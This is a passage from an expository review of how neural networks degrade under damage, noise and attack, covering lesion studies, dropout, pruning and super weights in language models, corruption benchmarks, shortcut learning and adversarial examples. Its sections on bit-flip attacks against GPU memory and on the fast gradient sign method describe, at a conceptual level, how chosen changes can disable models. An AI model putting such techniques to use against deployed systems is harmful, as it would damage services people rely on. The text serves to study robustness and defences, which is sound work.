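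These figures support a weaker claim than the one connectionists usually made. Performance fell through intermediate levels, as Plaut and Shallice say it should when knowledge is spread across many connections. But by most standards, a network isn't degrading gently if it loses at least half its vocabulary when 30% of one pathway is removed. The networks were tiny, with roughly 3,100 to 3,600 connections for 40 words, and probably had little spare capacity.

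Attractors can also weaken the warning that a gradual decline gives users. Plaut and Shallice found that networks with stronger attractors after the point of damage gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, because clean-up turns a degraded pattern into a definite word whether or not it is the right one. A user would have seen fewer blanks but had less reason to trust each answer. In the network with the strongest attractors, wrong words reached just over 30% of responses after one kind of lesion.

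Damage can also affect some tasks much more than others. When Hinton and Shallice cut connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, the network still read 75% of food words but at most 34% of the words in any other category. The effect did not appear in a second version of the network that differed only in its random starting weights. Neither an overall accuracy figure nor tests of the second network would have revealed it.

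### Whether the kind of damage matters

*On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) lists five ways to simulate damage: cutting connections, adding noise to the weights, removing units, adding noise to the activations, and shrinking all the weights by the same factor. Early studies, including Plaut and Shallice's, found that different methods produced much the same impairments, and most later modellers picked just one.

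Guest and colleagues tested this assumption on two published models. The first was a model of how people store knowledge about objects. Its designers had damaged it in two ways, which they took to represent two brain diseases. They reported that cutting connections impaired the naming of animals and artefacts alike, while adding noise to the weights impaired the naming of animals more. Guest and colleagues reproduced this result with one set of training examples, but with an earlier training set for the same model, cutting connections impaired the naming of artefacts more. The difference came from the statistics of the examples, including how many features the animals and artefacts had and how often those features occurred together.

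In the second, a model of routine actions, all the kinds of damage except shrinking the weights had equivalent effects. So one kind of damage sometimes has the same effects as another, but an engineer cannot assume this. A network's tolerance of damage depends partly on its training examples, and an evaluation of the design alone would miss this.

### Training a network to lose units

Developers can also train a network to cope with missing units. *Dropout*, which Srivastava and colleagues described in 2014, turns off each hidden unit with some probability, often one half, on every training step. All units are active after training. Dropout was meant to stop networks from memorising their training examples, but it also makes them less dependent on any one unit.

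The effect is easy to derive for an output that adds up contributions $c_i$ and aims at a target $t$. Suppose each unit drops out with probability $q$, and the remaining contributions grow by a factor of $1/(1-q)$ to keep the expected total the same. The expected squared error during training is then

$$\Big(t-\sum_i c_i\Big)^2 + \frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i c_i^2$$

The first term is the ordinary error, and the second penalizes large individual contributions. If 1,000 equal contributions add up to 1, their squares add up to 0.001. If one unit provides half of the total, the squares add up to about 0.25, so the penalty is about 250 times larger. Training therefore pushes the network towards the evenly shared output described at the start of this section. In networks with several layers, the mathematics is more complicated, but the effect is similar.

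In small-scale experiments, El Mhamdi and colleagues trained digit classifiers with dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The outputs of those trained with dropout changed less when units failed. They estimated that if a user accepted an average output error of 0.15, each of the three dropout networks could lose three units, but the network trained without dropout could not. At a stricter limit of 0.03, only the networks with the two highest dropout rates could lose even one unit.

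Senysh and Bychkov make a much stronger claim for dropout in their NeuroComp project. They state as a theorem, without proof, that a network trained with dropout degrades gracefully when units fail. Their design places each unit on its own cheap microcontroller, which meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's condition that units must be physically separate for distribution to protect against hardware faults.

Their supporting theorems don't fill the gap. One is that the expected change in output after losing a unit is "bounded", with no bound given. That is true of any network with finite weights and a limited range of inputs, with or without dropout. Another is that the critical threshold is 15–20% of the units in a layer, on the grounds that training with a dropout rate of one half rarely exposes the network to heavier losses. In fact, it usually does. In a layer of ten units, training at that rate drops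 exactly five units in about 25% of steps and exactly two in only 4%.

The experiment used ten inputs, two hidden layers of ten units, one output, and 5,000 artificial training examples. The table gives the mean squared error on test data.

| Hidden units lost | Error with dropout | Increase | Error without dropout | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0142 | | 0.0128 | |
| 3 | 0.0168 | 18% | 0.0312 | 144% |
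| 5 | 0.0211 | 49% | 0.0687 | 437% |
| 7 | 0.0398 | 180% | not reported | |

Dropout made the intact network slightly worse and the damaged one much better, as the derivation predicts. But the network trained with dropout also degrades faster as it loses more units. The first lost unit adds 0.0006 to the error and the seventh adds 0.0131, about 22 times as much. Senysh and Bychkov conclude that losing four to seven units causes an acceptable degradation of 10–30%, but their measurements range from 30% to 180%, and elsewhere they call the loss of seven units critical. Dropout helped one very small network on one artificial task, which is little evidence about larger networks and doesn't establish a general law.

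### Removing parts of a language model

Large language models have billions of weights, and researchers remove many of them to save memory and computing time. Removing them also tests how damage affects systems far larger than the reading networks. A common measure of the effect is *perplexity*, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that come next in a text.

Language models can still work well after losing whole layers. In a typical model, each layer adds its result to a running total that passes through the network, so removing a layer takes away its contribution but still lets the results of earlier layers reach later ones. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of adjacent layers from several open models, then briefly retrained the models to repair the damage. Llama 2 models kept most of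 their accuracy on multiple-choice questions until 45–55% of their layers were gone, when accuracy dropped sharply to the level of guessing. In Qwen models, this drop came at about 20%.

Their error in predicting the next word rose smoothly over the same range. The same damage looked graceful on one measure and brittle on the other, probably because a multiple-choice answer changes only when another option's score overtakes it. Kulakov and colleagues' warning about thresholds applies here too, since a test that stopped at 40% would have missed the collapse in Llama 2.

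Multiple-choice questions may also make the damaged models look more capable than they are. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that models can lose many deep layers with little effect on their scores when a test only compares the probabilities of given answers. When the models had to write out their answers, the middle and deeper layers were essential for reasoning and for staying coherent over long passages.

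*Pruning* removes individual weights, and the damage depends heavily on which ones are removed. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, set 60% of the 175 billion weights in OPT-175B to zero with little increase in perplexity. Their method chooses the weights carefully and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. Simply deleting the smallest weights did noticeable harm beyond 10% and ruined the model beyond 30%. The 60% figure therefore shows how much a careful method can remove, and is much weaker evidence of how well a model would tolerate accidental losses.

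Reducing numerical precision changes every weight slightly instead of deleting some. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui extended their bound to this case. In the worst case, all the rounding errors push the output in the same direction and accumulate through the layers, but in practice they mostly cancel. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) stored the weights of models of about the same size in three or four bits instead of the usual 16, with very little loss. Spare capacity seems to matter here as well. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found that rounding after training harms models more when they have trained on more data, possibly because they make fuller use of each weight.

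### A few weights that carry the model

The same work on rounding also showed that large models depend heavily on a few parts. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) found that in models above about 6.7 billion weights, a handful of positions in the internal signal carry extremely large values. Zeroing at most seven of these positions worsened perplexity by 600–1,000%, compared with about 0.1% for the same number of random positions.

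Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, narrowed this down to single weights, which they called super weights. In Llama-7B, setting one super weight out of nearly seven billion weights to zero raised perplexity about a thousandfold, reduced accuracy on standard tests to the level of guessing, and left the model unable to produce sensible text. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy by no more than a few percentage points. They found one to six super weights in each model they examined.

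The super weight sits in an early layer and produces one enormous activation, which the running total carries through the rest of the model. Without the weight, the model gives far too much probability to common words such as "the". Restoring the activation by hand recovered only part of the lost quality, so the weight must also matter in other ways.

This is the case of the single unit with half the total, but in a system that otherwise spreads its work across many weights. A model with seven billion weights and one super weight would pass almost any test that removed a few weights at random, since even a fault that deletes 1,000 random weights has only about a one in seven million chance of hitting the super weight. The size of a weight is also a poor guide to its importance, which depends on the signal it multiplies and what later layers do with the result.

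More recent work suggests that larger models still have this problem. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for critical units in models of up to 72 billion weights and found that disrupting a very small set of these units made even the largest model collapse. As they disabled more of the units, performance changed abruptly at certain points instead of declining steadily.

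### Errors in memory

Pruning sets a weight to zero, which corresponds to a crash, but a memory error can do more damage. Computers store each weight as a row of bits, and in the common 16-bit format some of those bits hold an exponent, which sets the number's scale. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.01 changes it to about 655. This kind of fault is much closer to El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's Byzantine unit, and many modern networks use activation functions that put no upper limit on a unit's output.

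A few well-chosen errors can disable a network even when its weights have no exponents. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) studied an image classifier that stored its weights as 8-bit whole numbers, which limits how far one flip can move a weight. Flipping 13 selected bits out of 93 million lowered its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point. The gap between the average case and the worst case is therefore as wide for damaged weights as it was for disturbed images in the first section.

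Researchers had shown such errors mainly in the memory of ordinary processors, but most large networks run on graphics processors (GPUs). *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that an attacker who shares a GPU can cause bit errors in its memory too. In tests of image classifiers on an Nvidia A6000, a single flipped bit cut accuracy from about 80% to 0.1% in the worst case.

Language models are vulnerable to the same kind of error. In *GenBFA*, Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) simulated such errors in an 8-bit version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights. Flipping three chosen bits reduced its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 67.3% to zero. Guessing would earn 25% on four-option questions, so the model had evidently stopped giving usable answers.

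The usual protection is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair a single flipped bit before the network uses the weight. After the GPUHammer result, Nvidia advised customers to turn it on. On the A6000, it can slow a network by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of the memory.

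## Noisy and unfamiliar inputs

Error-correcting memory keeps a network's weights intact, but the network can still receive a bad input. A camera may be out of focus, or a user may phrase a question in a way that never occurred in training. Nobody chooses these inputs to cause harm, so the network's average performance on them matters most.

### How noise and blur change an answer

The photograph of a cat in the first section had a margin of 1.5 over "dog". Random noise adds a small random number $\delta_i$ to each pixel. If the noise is weak, each pixel affects the margin $m$ roughly in proportion to its change, so the new margin is

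$$m' \approx m + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

where $g_i$ is the sensitivity of the margin to pixel $i$. Random changes mostly cancel, unlike the chosen changes in the next section. They leave a scatter around 1.5 that widens as the noise grows. If the scatter follows a bell curve and "dog" is the only serious rival, the answer is still "cat" for 99.9% of noise patterns when the standard deviation of the scatter is 0.5, for 84% when it is 1.5, and for 69% when it is 3. Each noisy copy gets one definite answer, but the chance that it is the right one declines smoothly.

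Blur pushes the margin in a consistent direction. It replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, which erases fine detail such as fur before the outline. Suppose a cat's fur contributes 1.8 to the margin of "cat" over "dog", while its outline looks slightly like a dog's and contributes −0.3. If blur halves the fur's contribution, the margin falls to 0.6. If less than a sixth of the fur's contribution remains, the margin is negative and the network classifies the image as "dog".

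Some evidence suggests that this kind of shrinkage happens in real networks. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work by Bao and colleagues on CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. As corruption increased, CLIP's internal representations of different classes moved closer together, which should narrow the margins.

### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C, the standard test of how networks handle corrupted images, from the validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They applied 15 corruptions at five levels of severity each, including grainy noise, several kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, changes in brightness and contrast, and JPEG compression artefacts. Networks being tested must not have been trained on these corruptions.

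Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate at severity $s$ of corruption $c$, the *corruption error* is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images:

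$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

The table gives both scores as percentages, averaged over the 15 corruptions. The error rates on corrupted images follow from the published scores.

| Network | Error, clean | Error, corrupted | Increase | Mean CE | Mean relative CE |
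|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 79% | 35 points | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 61% | 37 points | 76.7 | 105.0 |

ResNet-50, a much stronger network from 2015, made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but only because it started from a lower error rate. It lost slightly more accuracy than AlexNet, so by this measure several years of progress had not made networks degrade more gracefully. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that some larger networks did better, including ResNeXt-101, which had a mean relative corruption error of 80.1. They attributed its result to greater capacity and redundancy. Spare capacity also seemed to help against damaged weights.

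Removing noise from images before classifying them can increase a network's errors. A standard noise-removal method raised ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because it also smoothed away detail that the network needed.

In a companion test, ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich gradually altered each photograph over more than 30 frames. When they altered its scale, ResNet-18's answer changed from one frame to the next 15.6% of the time. An average accuracy curve would not show this instability, because newly correct answers offset new errors.

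Whether the benchmark is too harsh depends partly on what it is used for. It may be too harsh at the highest severity, which *SwordBench* (2026) left out because the corruption often hides the object, in which case no classifier could be expected to succeed. At lower severities, CLIP's accuracy did not visibly suffer until level 3 under one kind of noise and level 4 under another. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes another objection, that the test assumes a network has no prior knowledge of a corruption even if it meets the same one repeatedly. For example, a network whose camera has spent an hour in fog could in principle adjust to it.

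### People and networks under the same noise

Human performance is a fairer measure of how much information a damaged image still contains. For *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues collected 82,880 human judgements on images with twelve kinds of distortion. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. Three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs classified images with the same distortions.

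People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did better under all the other distortions, slightly for low contrast and by more for noise, blur and rotation. The networks' errors also became less varied as the signal weakened. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 classified almost everything as "bottle", while human answers stayed spread fairly evenly over the 16 categories. Heavy noise therefore shifts the margin as well as scattering it, because the network responds to the noise as though it were evidence for a particular object.

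Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on distorted images. A network trained on one distortion beat people on it by a wide margin, so the design of the network was not the obstacle. But the skill hardly transferred to other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on one performed close to chance on the other. Even a network trained on eight kinds of image at once, but without one of these two kinds of noise, reached only about 11–14% accuracy on the missing one, compared with over 70% for a network that had trained on it. Guessing would give about 6%.

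This looks like a different kind of brittleness from the one ImageNet-C measures. These networks tolerated higher levels of a familiar noise very well but failed on a slightly different noise, so a performance curve for the familiar noise would have been misleading.

### How far later models closed the gap

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. The best models now matched or exceeded people on most of the sets. The amount of training data made the biggest difference. The strongest models were trained on 14 million to 940 million images instead of about one million. People again saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, so they might have done better with more time.

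Networks trained on attacked images did worse than expected. Stronger training of this kind made them more susceptible to random distortions, and rotating an image by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%. In *PRBench*, similar training had improved tolerance of random noise, but the disturbances there were small changes to pixel values, which are much closer to what the training covered than a rotation is.

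More data could have helped simply by making the distortions familiar. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web images already contain blur, noise and JPEG artefacts, so ImageNet-C no longer tests unfamiliar input for models trained on them. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 vision models and 19 people. Accuracy fell much more steeply than on ImageNet-C as the distortions grew stronger. The best models still matched or beat the best people on most of the distortions, but people did better on the strongest version of one.

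Li and colleagues also trained one large model on the distorted images to check how much information those images still held. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered with stickers, so many of its original errors were avoidable. The result also suggests that the old problem persists in a milder form, since a model trained on a particular distortion still does far better on it than a general model that is unfamiliar with it.

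Equal accuracy does not mean equal mistakes. To compare errors, researchers use a statistic that removes agreement due to chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{o-e}{1-e}$$

Here $o$ is the share of images that two observers both get right or both get wrong, and $e$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. If both are right 90% of the time, $e$ is 0.82, so agreement on 88% of images gives a $\kappa$ of only 0.33. Li and colleagues found $\kappa$ values between 0 and about 0.4 for people and models. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 2021 data using a scale based on how difficult people found each distortion. People still often beat the models under strong blur, and no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another.

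When a network's errors differ from a person's, a human reviewer can catch mistakes that no person would make, but it is harder to predict where the network will fail. A second network is often a weaker check than a person. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that most models made highly similar errors even when their designs differed, so three networks that vote on an answer may well be wrong together.

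The newest results concern vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of them with 133 image alterations. On the MMBench test, a severe loss of brightness lowered the scores of nine of the models by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while mild glass blur, which would hardly bother most people, lowered them by 8.1. About 65% to 90% of the mild alterations lowered a model's score by no more than one point. The worst cases, mostly changes of resolution or shape, lowered scores by up to 34 points. Larger size did not prevent large drops, as the worst drop for the largest Qwen model was slightly bigger than for the smallest.

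These models degrade gracefully under most everyday disturbances but are brittle under a few. An evaluator who averages over all 133 alterations would miss those few, and one who chooses which disturbances to test by how bad they look might leave them out.

### Shortcut learning

Li and colleagues suspect that the best models recognise some covered objects from the background. This would be an example of *shortcut learning*, in which a network relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no necessary connection to it. The best-known example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), by Beery, Van Horn and Perona. An image-recognition system identified cows on alpine pastures but failed on cows at the beach, apparently because it had learned to use the grass.

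A hypothetical example shows why ordinary tests miss this. Suppose 95% of the cows in a collection of images stand on grass and only 5% of the other animals do. A classifier that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass will be right 95% of the time, so it will score higher than one that uses the animal's shape and is right 92% of the time. It will also score higher on a test set from the same collection, which has the same pattern, even though it would miss every cow on a beach.

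Gradient descent separates the cow from the grass only through their effect on the error. Once the network gets 95% of its training examples right by using the grass, most examples produce little error, so further training does little to make it learn the cow's shape. The network may therefore reach high accuracy without learning what its developers intended.

This kind of failure can also look gradual in a benchmark. Suppose a classifier recognises cows in most photographs but fails completely on those taken at a beach. If the share of beach photographs rises from 10% to 20% to 30%, average accuracy falls steadily, even though the classifier itself hasn't changed. For a farmer whose herd grazes by the sea, the classifier would fail completely.

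Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2025), in *A.I. Robustness*, mention that Tesla's Full Self-Driving mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. In ordinary driving, a bright yellow disc ahead is nearly always a traffic light, so the system may have relied on a shortcut, though this incident alone can't confirm it.

Shortcuts might also explain why different networks make the same mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues predicted in 2021 that two networks with the same design but very different training data would agree less than two networks with different designs but the same data, and reported evidence for this. If they are right, training a backup network on different data matters more than giving it a different design.

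### Rewording a question

Language models have a similar problem when a question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school-level arithmetic problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Scores varied between versions, and changing the numbers lowered them more than changing the names. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, which suggests that they had partly memorised a public test.

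Small differences in these scores are weak evidence. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem, its score will typically vary by about three percentage points between sets of 100 problems by luck alone.

In a second experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a statement that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the text adds that five of them were a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, a much larger effect than in the first experiment. The models may have misread the question rather than failed at arithmetic, since word problems seldom contain irrelevant details and a reader might reasonably assume that the five small kiwis mattered. But users also include irrelevant details, so the same error could occur in practice.

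Later tests found the same weakness in models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) reported in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* that models were more than twice as likely to answer a maths problem wrongly when it included the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. They had searched for sentences with this effect, so the result is closer to the worst case than to the average.

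In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues altered 279 difficult problems in two ways. One kind of change left the original method of solution valid, and the other kept the wording similar but made that method fail. The second kind lowered the accuracy of o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by about 16 percentage points. Some models applied the familiar method without checking whether it still worked. They relied on how a problem looked, much as an image classifier can rely on grass in the background. But the new problems may also be harder, which could explain part of the drop.

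Newer models have since replaced all the models in these tests, so the figures are better evidence of how such failures arise than of how often they happen now.

### Confidence and silent failure

A decline in accuracy does less harm if the system's confidence declines with it. A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of all the answers it gives with 90% confidence, 90% are right. Classifiers usually compute confidence from the class scores $z_k$:

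$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With only two serious candidates, the network's confidence depends only on the margin between their logits. A margin of 1.5 gives a confidence of 82%, and a margin of 0.5 gives 62%. If a disturbance shrinks the margin before it changes the answer, the falling confidence is a warning. But if noise strongly activates a wrong answer, such as "bottle", the network may give that answer with a wide margin and high confidence.

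The table shows an invented classifier that loses calibration as blur increases.

| Severity of blur | Correct | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 1 | 85% | 88% | 3 points |
| 3 | 65% | 80% | 15 points |
| 5 | 40% | 70% | 30 points |

As inputs get noisier, the model's confidence falls much more slowly than its accuracy. At severity 5, a user who trusts that confidence will expect 30 wrong answers in every 100 but get 60.

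Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in 2017 that the accurate networks of the time were generally overconfident even on ordinary images. A simple correction, *temperature scaling*, divides all the scores by a constant that developers choose using held-out data. With a constant of 2, the cat's 82% becomes 68%, but the answer stays the same. A constant that suits clean images may not suit blurred ones, however. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested several methods on the corruptions from ImageNet-C and found that calibration generally got worse as severity increased. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks held up best. Minderer and colleagues reported in 2021 that some newer image models were better calibrated and lost less calibration under distribution shift, so the problem is not inherent in neural networks.

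The decline can be even harder to notice in systems that write sentences. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives the captions that LLaVA, a vision-language model, produced for one picture under increasing glass blur. The caption describes a table with a vase of flowers at level 1, a room with a window at level 3, and a window with the reflection of a person at level 5. The last caption is as fluent as the first, and nothing in it shows that the model could no longer make out the picture. The models in *VLM-RobustBench* still did fairly well on MMBench with no image at all. Molmo2-8B, for example, scored about 40%, compared with 88.4% with the image.

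Common ways of scoring language models may encourage this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will score higher than one that admits uncertainty. A better rule would take account of what an error costs. Let $c_e$ be the cost of a wrong answer that nobody notices and $c_s$ the cost of stopping with an error message. If the probability of a right answer is $p$, answering is cheaper on average when

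$$p > 1-\frac{c_s}{c_e}$$

If a silent error is 2.5 times as bad as a stop, the system should answer only when $p$ is above 60%. At severity 5, the classifier in the table would typically answer, because its average confidence is 70%. But its true accuracy is 40%, so the expected loss from answering is 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 times the loss from stopping. At severity 3 the ratio is 0.875, so answering is still the better choice.

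A program that gradually loses accuracy without warning is safer than one that stops, but only while its accuracy remains high enough for the task. Below that level, the program that stops does less harm, even though its performance curve looks more brittle. This assumes that stopping has no serious consequences. A program that reads X-rays can pass a doubtful image to a radiologist, but a car that shuts down in fast traffic may be more dangerous than one that continues with a poor view of the road.

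## Why small chosen changes to an input cause large errors

Random noise lowers a network's accuracy gradually because the effects of the individual pixel changes on the scores mostly cancel. Anyone who can choose the change to each pixel can make those effects add up instead. The connectionist claim about noisy input therefore does not apply to inputs designed to cause an error.

### How researchers found adversarial examples

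Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, expected a good image classifier to ignore changes too small for a person to notice, since they do not alter what a picture shows. To test this, they searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a wrong answer of their choice. For an image $x$ with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong class $l$, they wanted the change $r$ that solves

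$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and } \ x+r\in[0,1]^n$$

Here $f$ gives the network's answer, and $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for class $l$. The method resembles training, except that it adjusts the pixels while keeping the weights fixed.

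The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network. They called the results *adversarial examples*. AlexNet classified every photograph in a randomly chosen set as "ostrich" after changes of about 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

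It was unclear how a network could do well on new images and still fail on slightly altered versions of almost all of them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare yet close to almost every image, like the rational numbers among the real numbers, so random tests would almost never include one. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could magnify a change. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000, so a small change could grow through the layers, much as errors from failed units can in a damaged network. But these upper limits show only that large errors are possible.

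### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation, which needs no deep network at all. Suppose a score is just a weighted sum of the inputs, $\sum_i w_i x_i$. If an attacker changes each input by $\eta_i$, the score changes by $\sum_i w_i\eta_i$. When no input may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker gets the largest increase by raising every input with a positive weight and lowering every input with a negative one:

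$$\eta_i = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w_i), \qquad \sum_i w_i\eta_i = \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs.

Take 10,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of 0.01 per input. Each input then shifts the score by 0.0001, and if all the shifts have the same sign they add up to 1.0. If the signs are random, the shifts average out to zero, with some scatter. The variances of independent shifts add, so the total variance is $n(\varepsilon m)^2$ and the typical shift is its square root, $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon m$, or 0.01. (This treats all the weights as about the same size.)

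| Inputs | Shift, aligned signs | Typical shift, random signs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

The ratio is $n/\sqrt{n} = \sqrt{n}$ because each input adds its full effect to the aligned shift, while random shifts mostly cancel one another. Networks with more inputs usually have smaller weights, which lowers both shifts but leaves the ratio the same.

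The cat in the first section had a margin of 1.5 over "dog". If that margin has the sensitivities of this example, with 10,000 pixels, an aligned change of 0.015 per pixel, or about four of the 255 brightness steps, erases it. Changes with random signs would typically need to be 1.5 per pixel to shift the margin that much, but the whole range from black to white is only 1. Random testing will not find the aligned pattern by luck, since random changes of 0.01 per pixel reduce the margin by even 0.05 only about once in 3.5 million tries.

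A deep network is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that most are close enough to one near any given image, because designers choose nearly straight activation functions to make training easier. The attacker can then use the gradient of the loss in place of the weights:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big)$$

This is the *fast gradient sign method*, and it needs only one gradient calculation per image. In the best-known example, shifting each pixel by 0.007 changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". A linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong after changes of 0.25 per pixel, which are visible but leave the digits readable. At the same strength, a nonlinear network got 89.4% of digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers, so a user could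 not have spotted the errors from its confidence.

Another type of network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern, also misclassified many of the altered digits (55.4%). But its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits, so its low confidence was a warning that it might be wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues could not build deep versions that learned well, and the simple version generalises poorly.

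They also found that as they moved an image further in the harmful direction, the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of distances. This is evidence against the idea that errors lie in densely scattered pockets. An attacker therefore needs only a roughly correct direction and a large enough step.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted but disputed it, because linear classifiers are not always vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear around an image. Many networks are made up of many linear pieces, and a path in the fast-gradient direction crossed significantly more of them than a path in a random direction. The network is therefore not a single linear piece along that path, but the pieces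 could still slope in much the same direction, which is all the attack requires.

The evidence for the right answer can also add up over thousands of pixels, which points to a more basic gap in this explanation. The large number of inputs explains why a chosen change has a much larger effect than a random one, but not why training leaves the network sensitive to patterns that people ignore. The other explanations mostly try to answer that question.

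### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ordinary training favours any pattern that helps to predict the right answer, whether or not a person can see it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain many faint patterns of this kind and that attacks work by altering them. For two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, they define a *feature* as any number $f(x)$ that one can compute from an image, scaled to average zero. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and *robust* if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

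$$\text{useful: } \ \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0 \qquad\quad \text{robust: } \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A *non-robust feature* is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse it.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random target class for each training image in CIFAR-10, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as the target, and relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the labels would look random to a person. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the right labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

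In a stricter version, the target depended on the original class, so that every dog might become a "cat". A network that relied on visible shapes would then have called real dogs cats, but the new network still got 43.7% right. The small changes must therefore contain patterns that also help to identify real cats.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an attack-trained network used, and ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. So the vulnerability comes partly from the data, as shortcut learning does. But these faint patterns, unlike the grass behind the cows, still help the network classify new photographs until someone alters the patterns.

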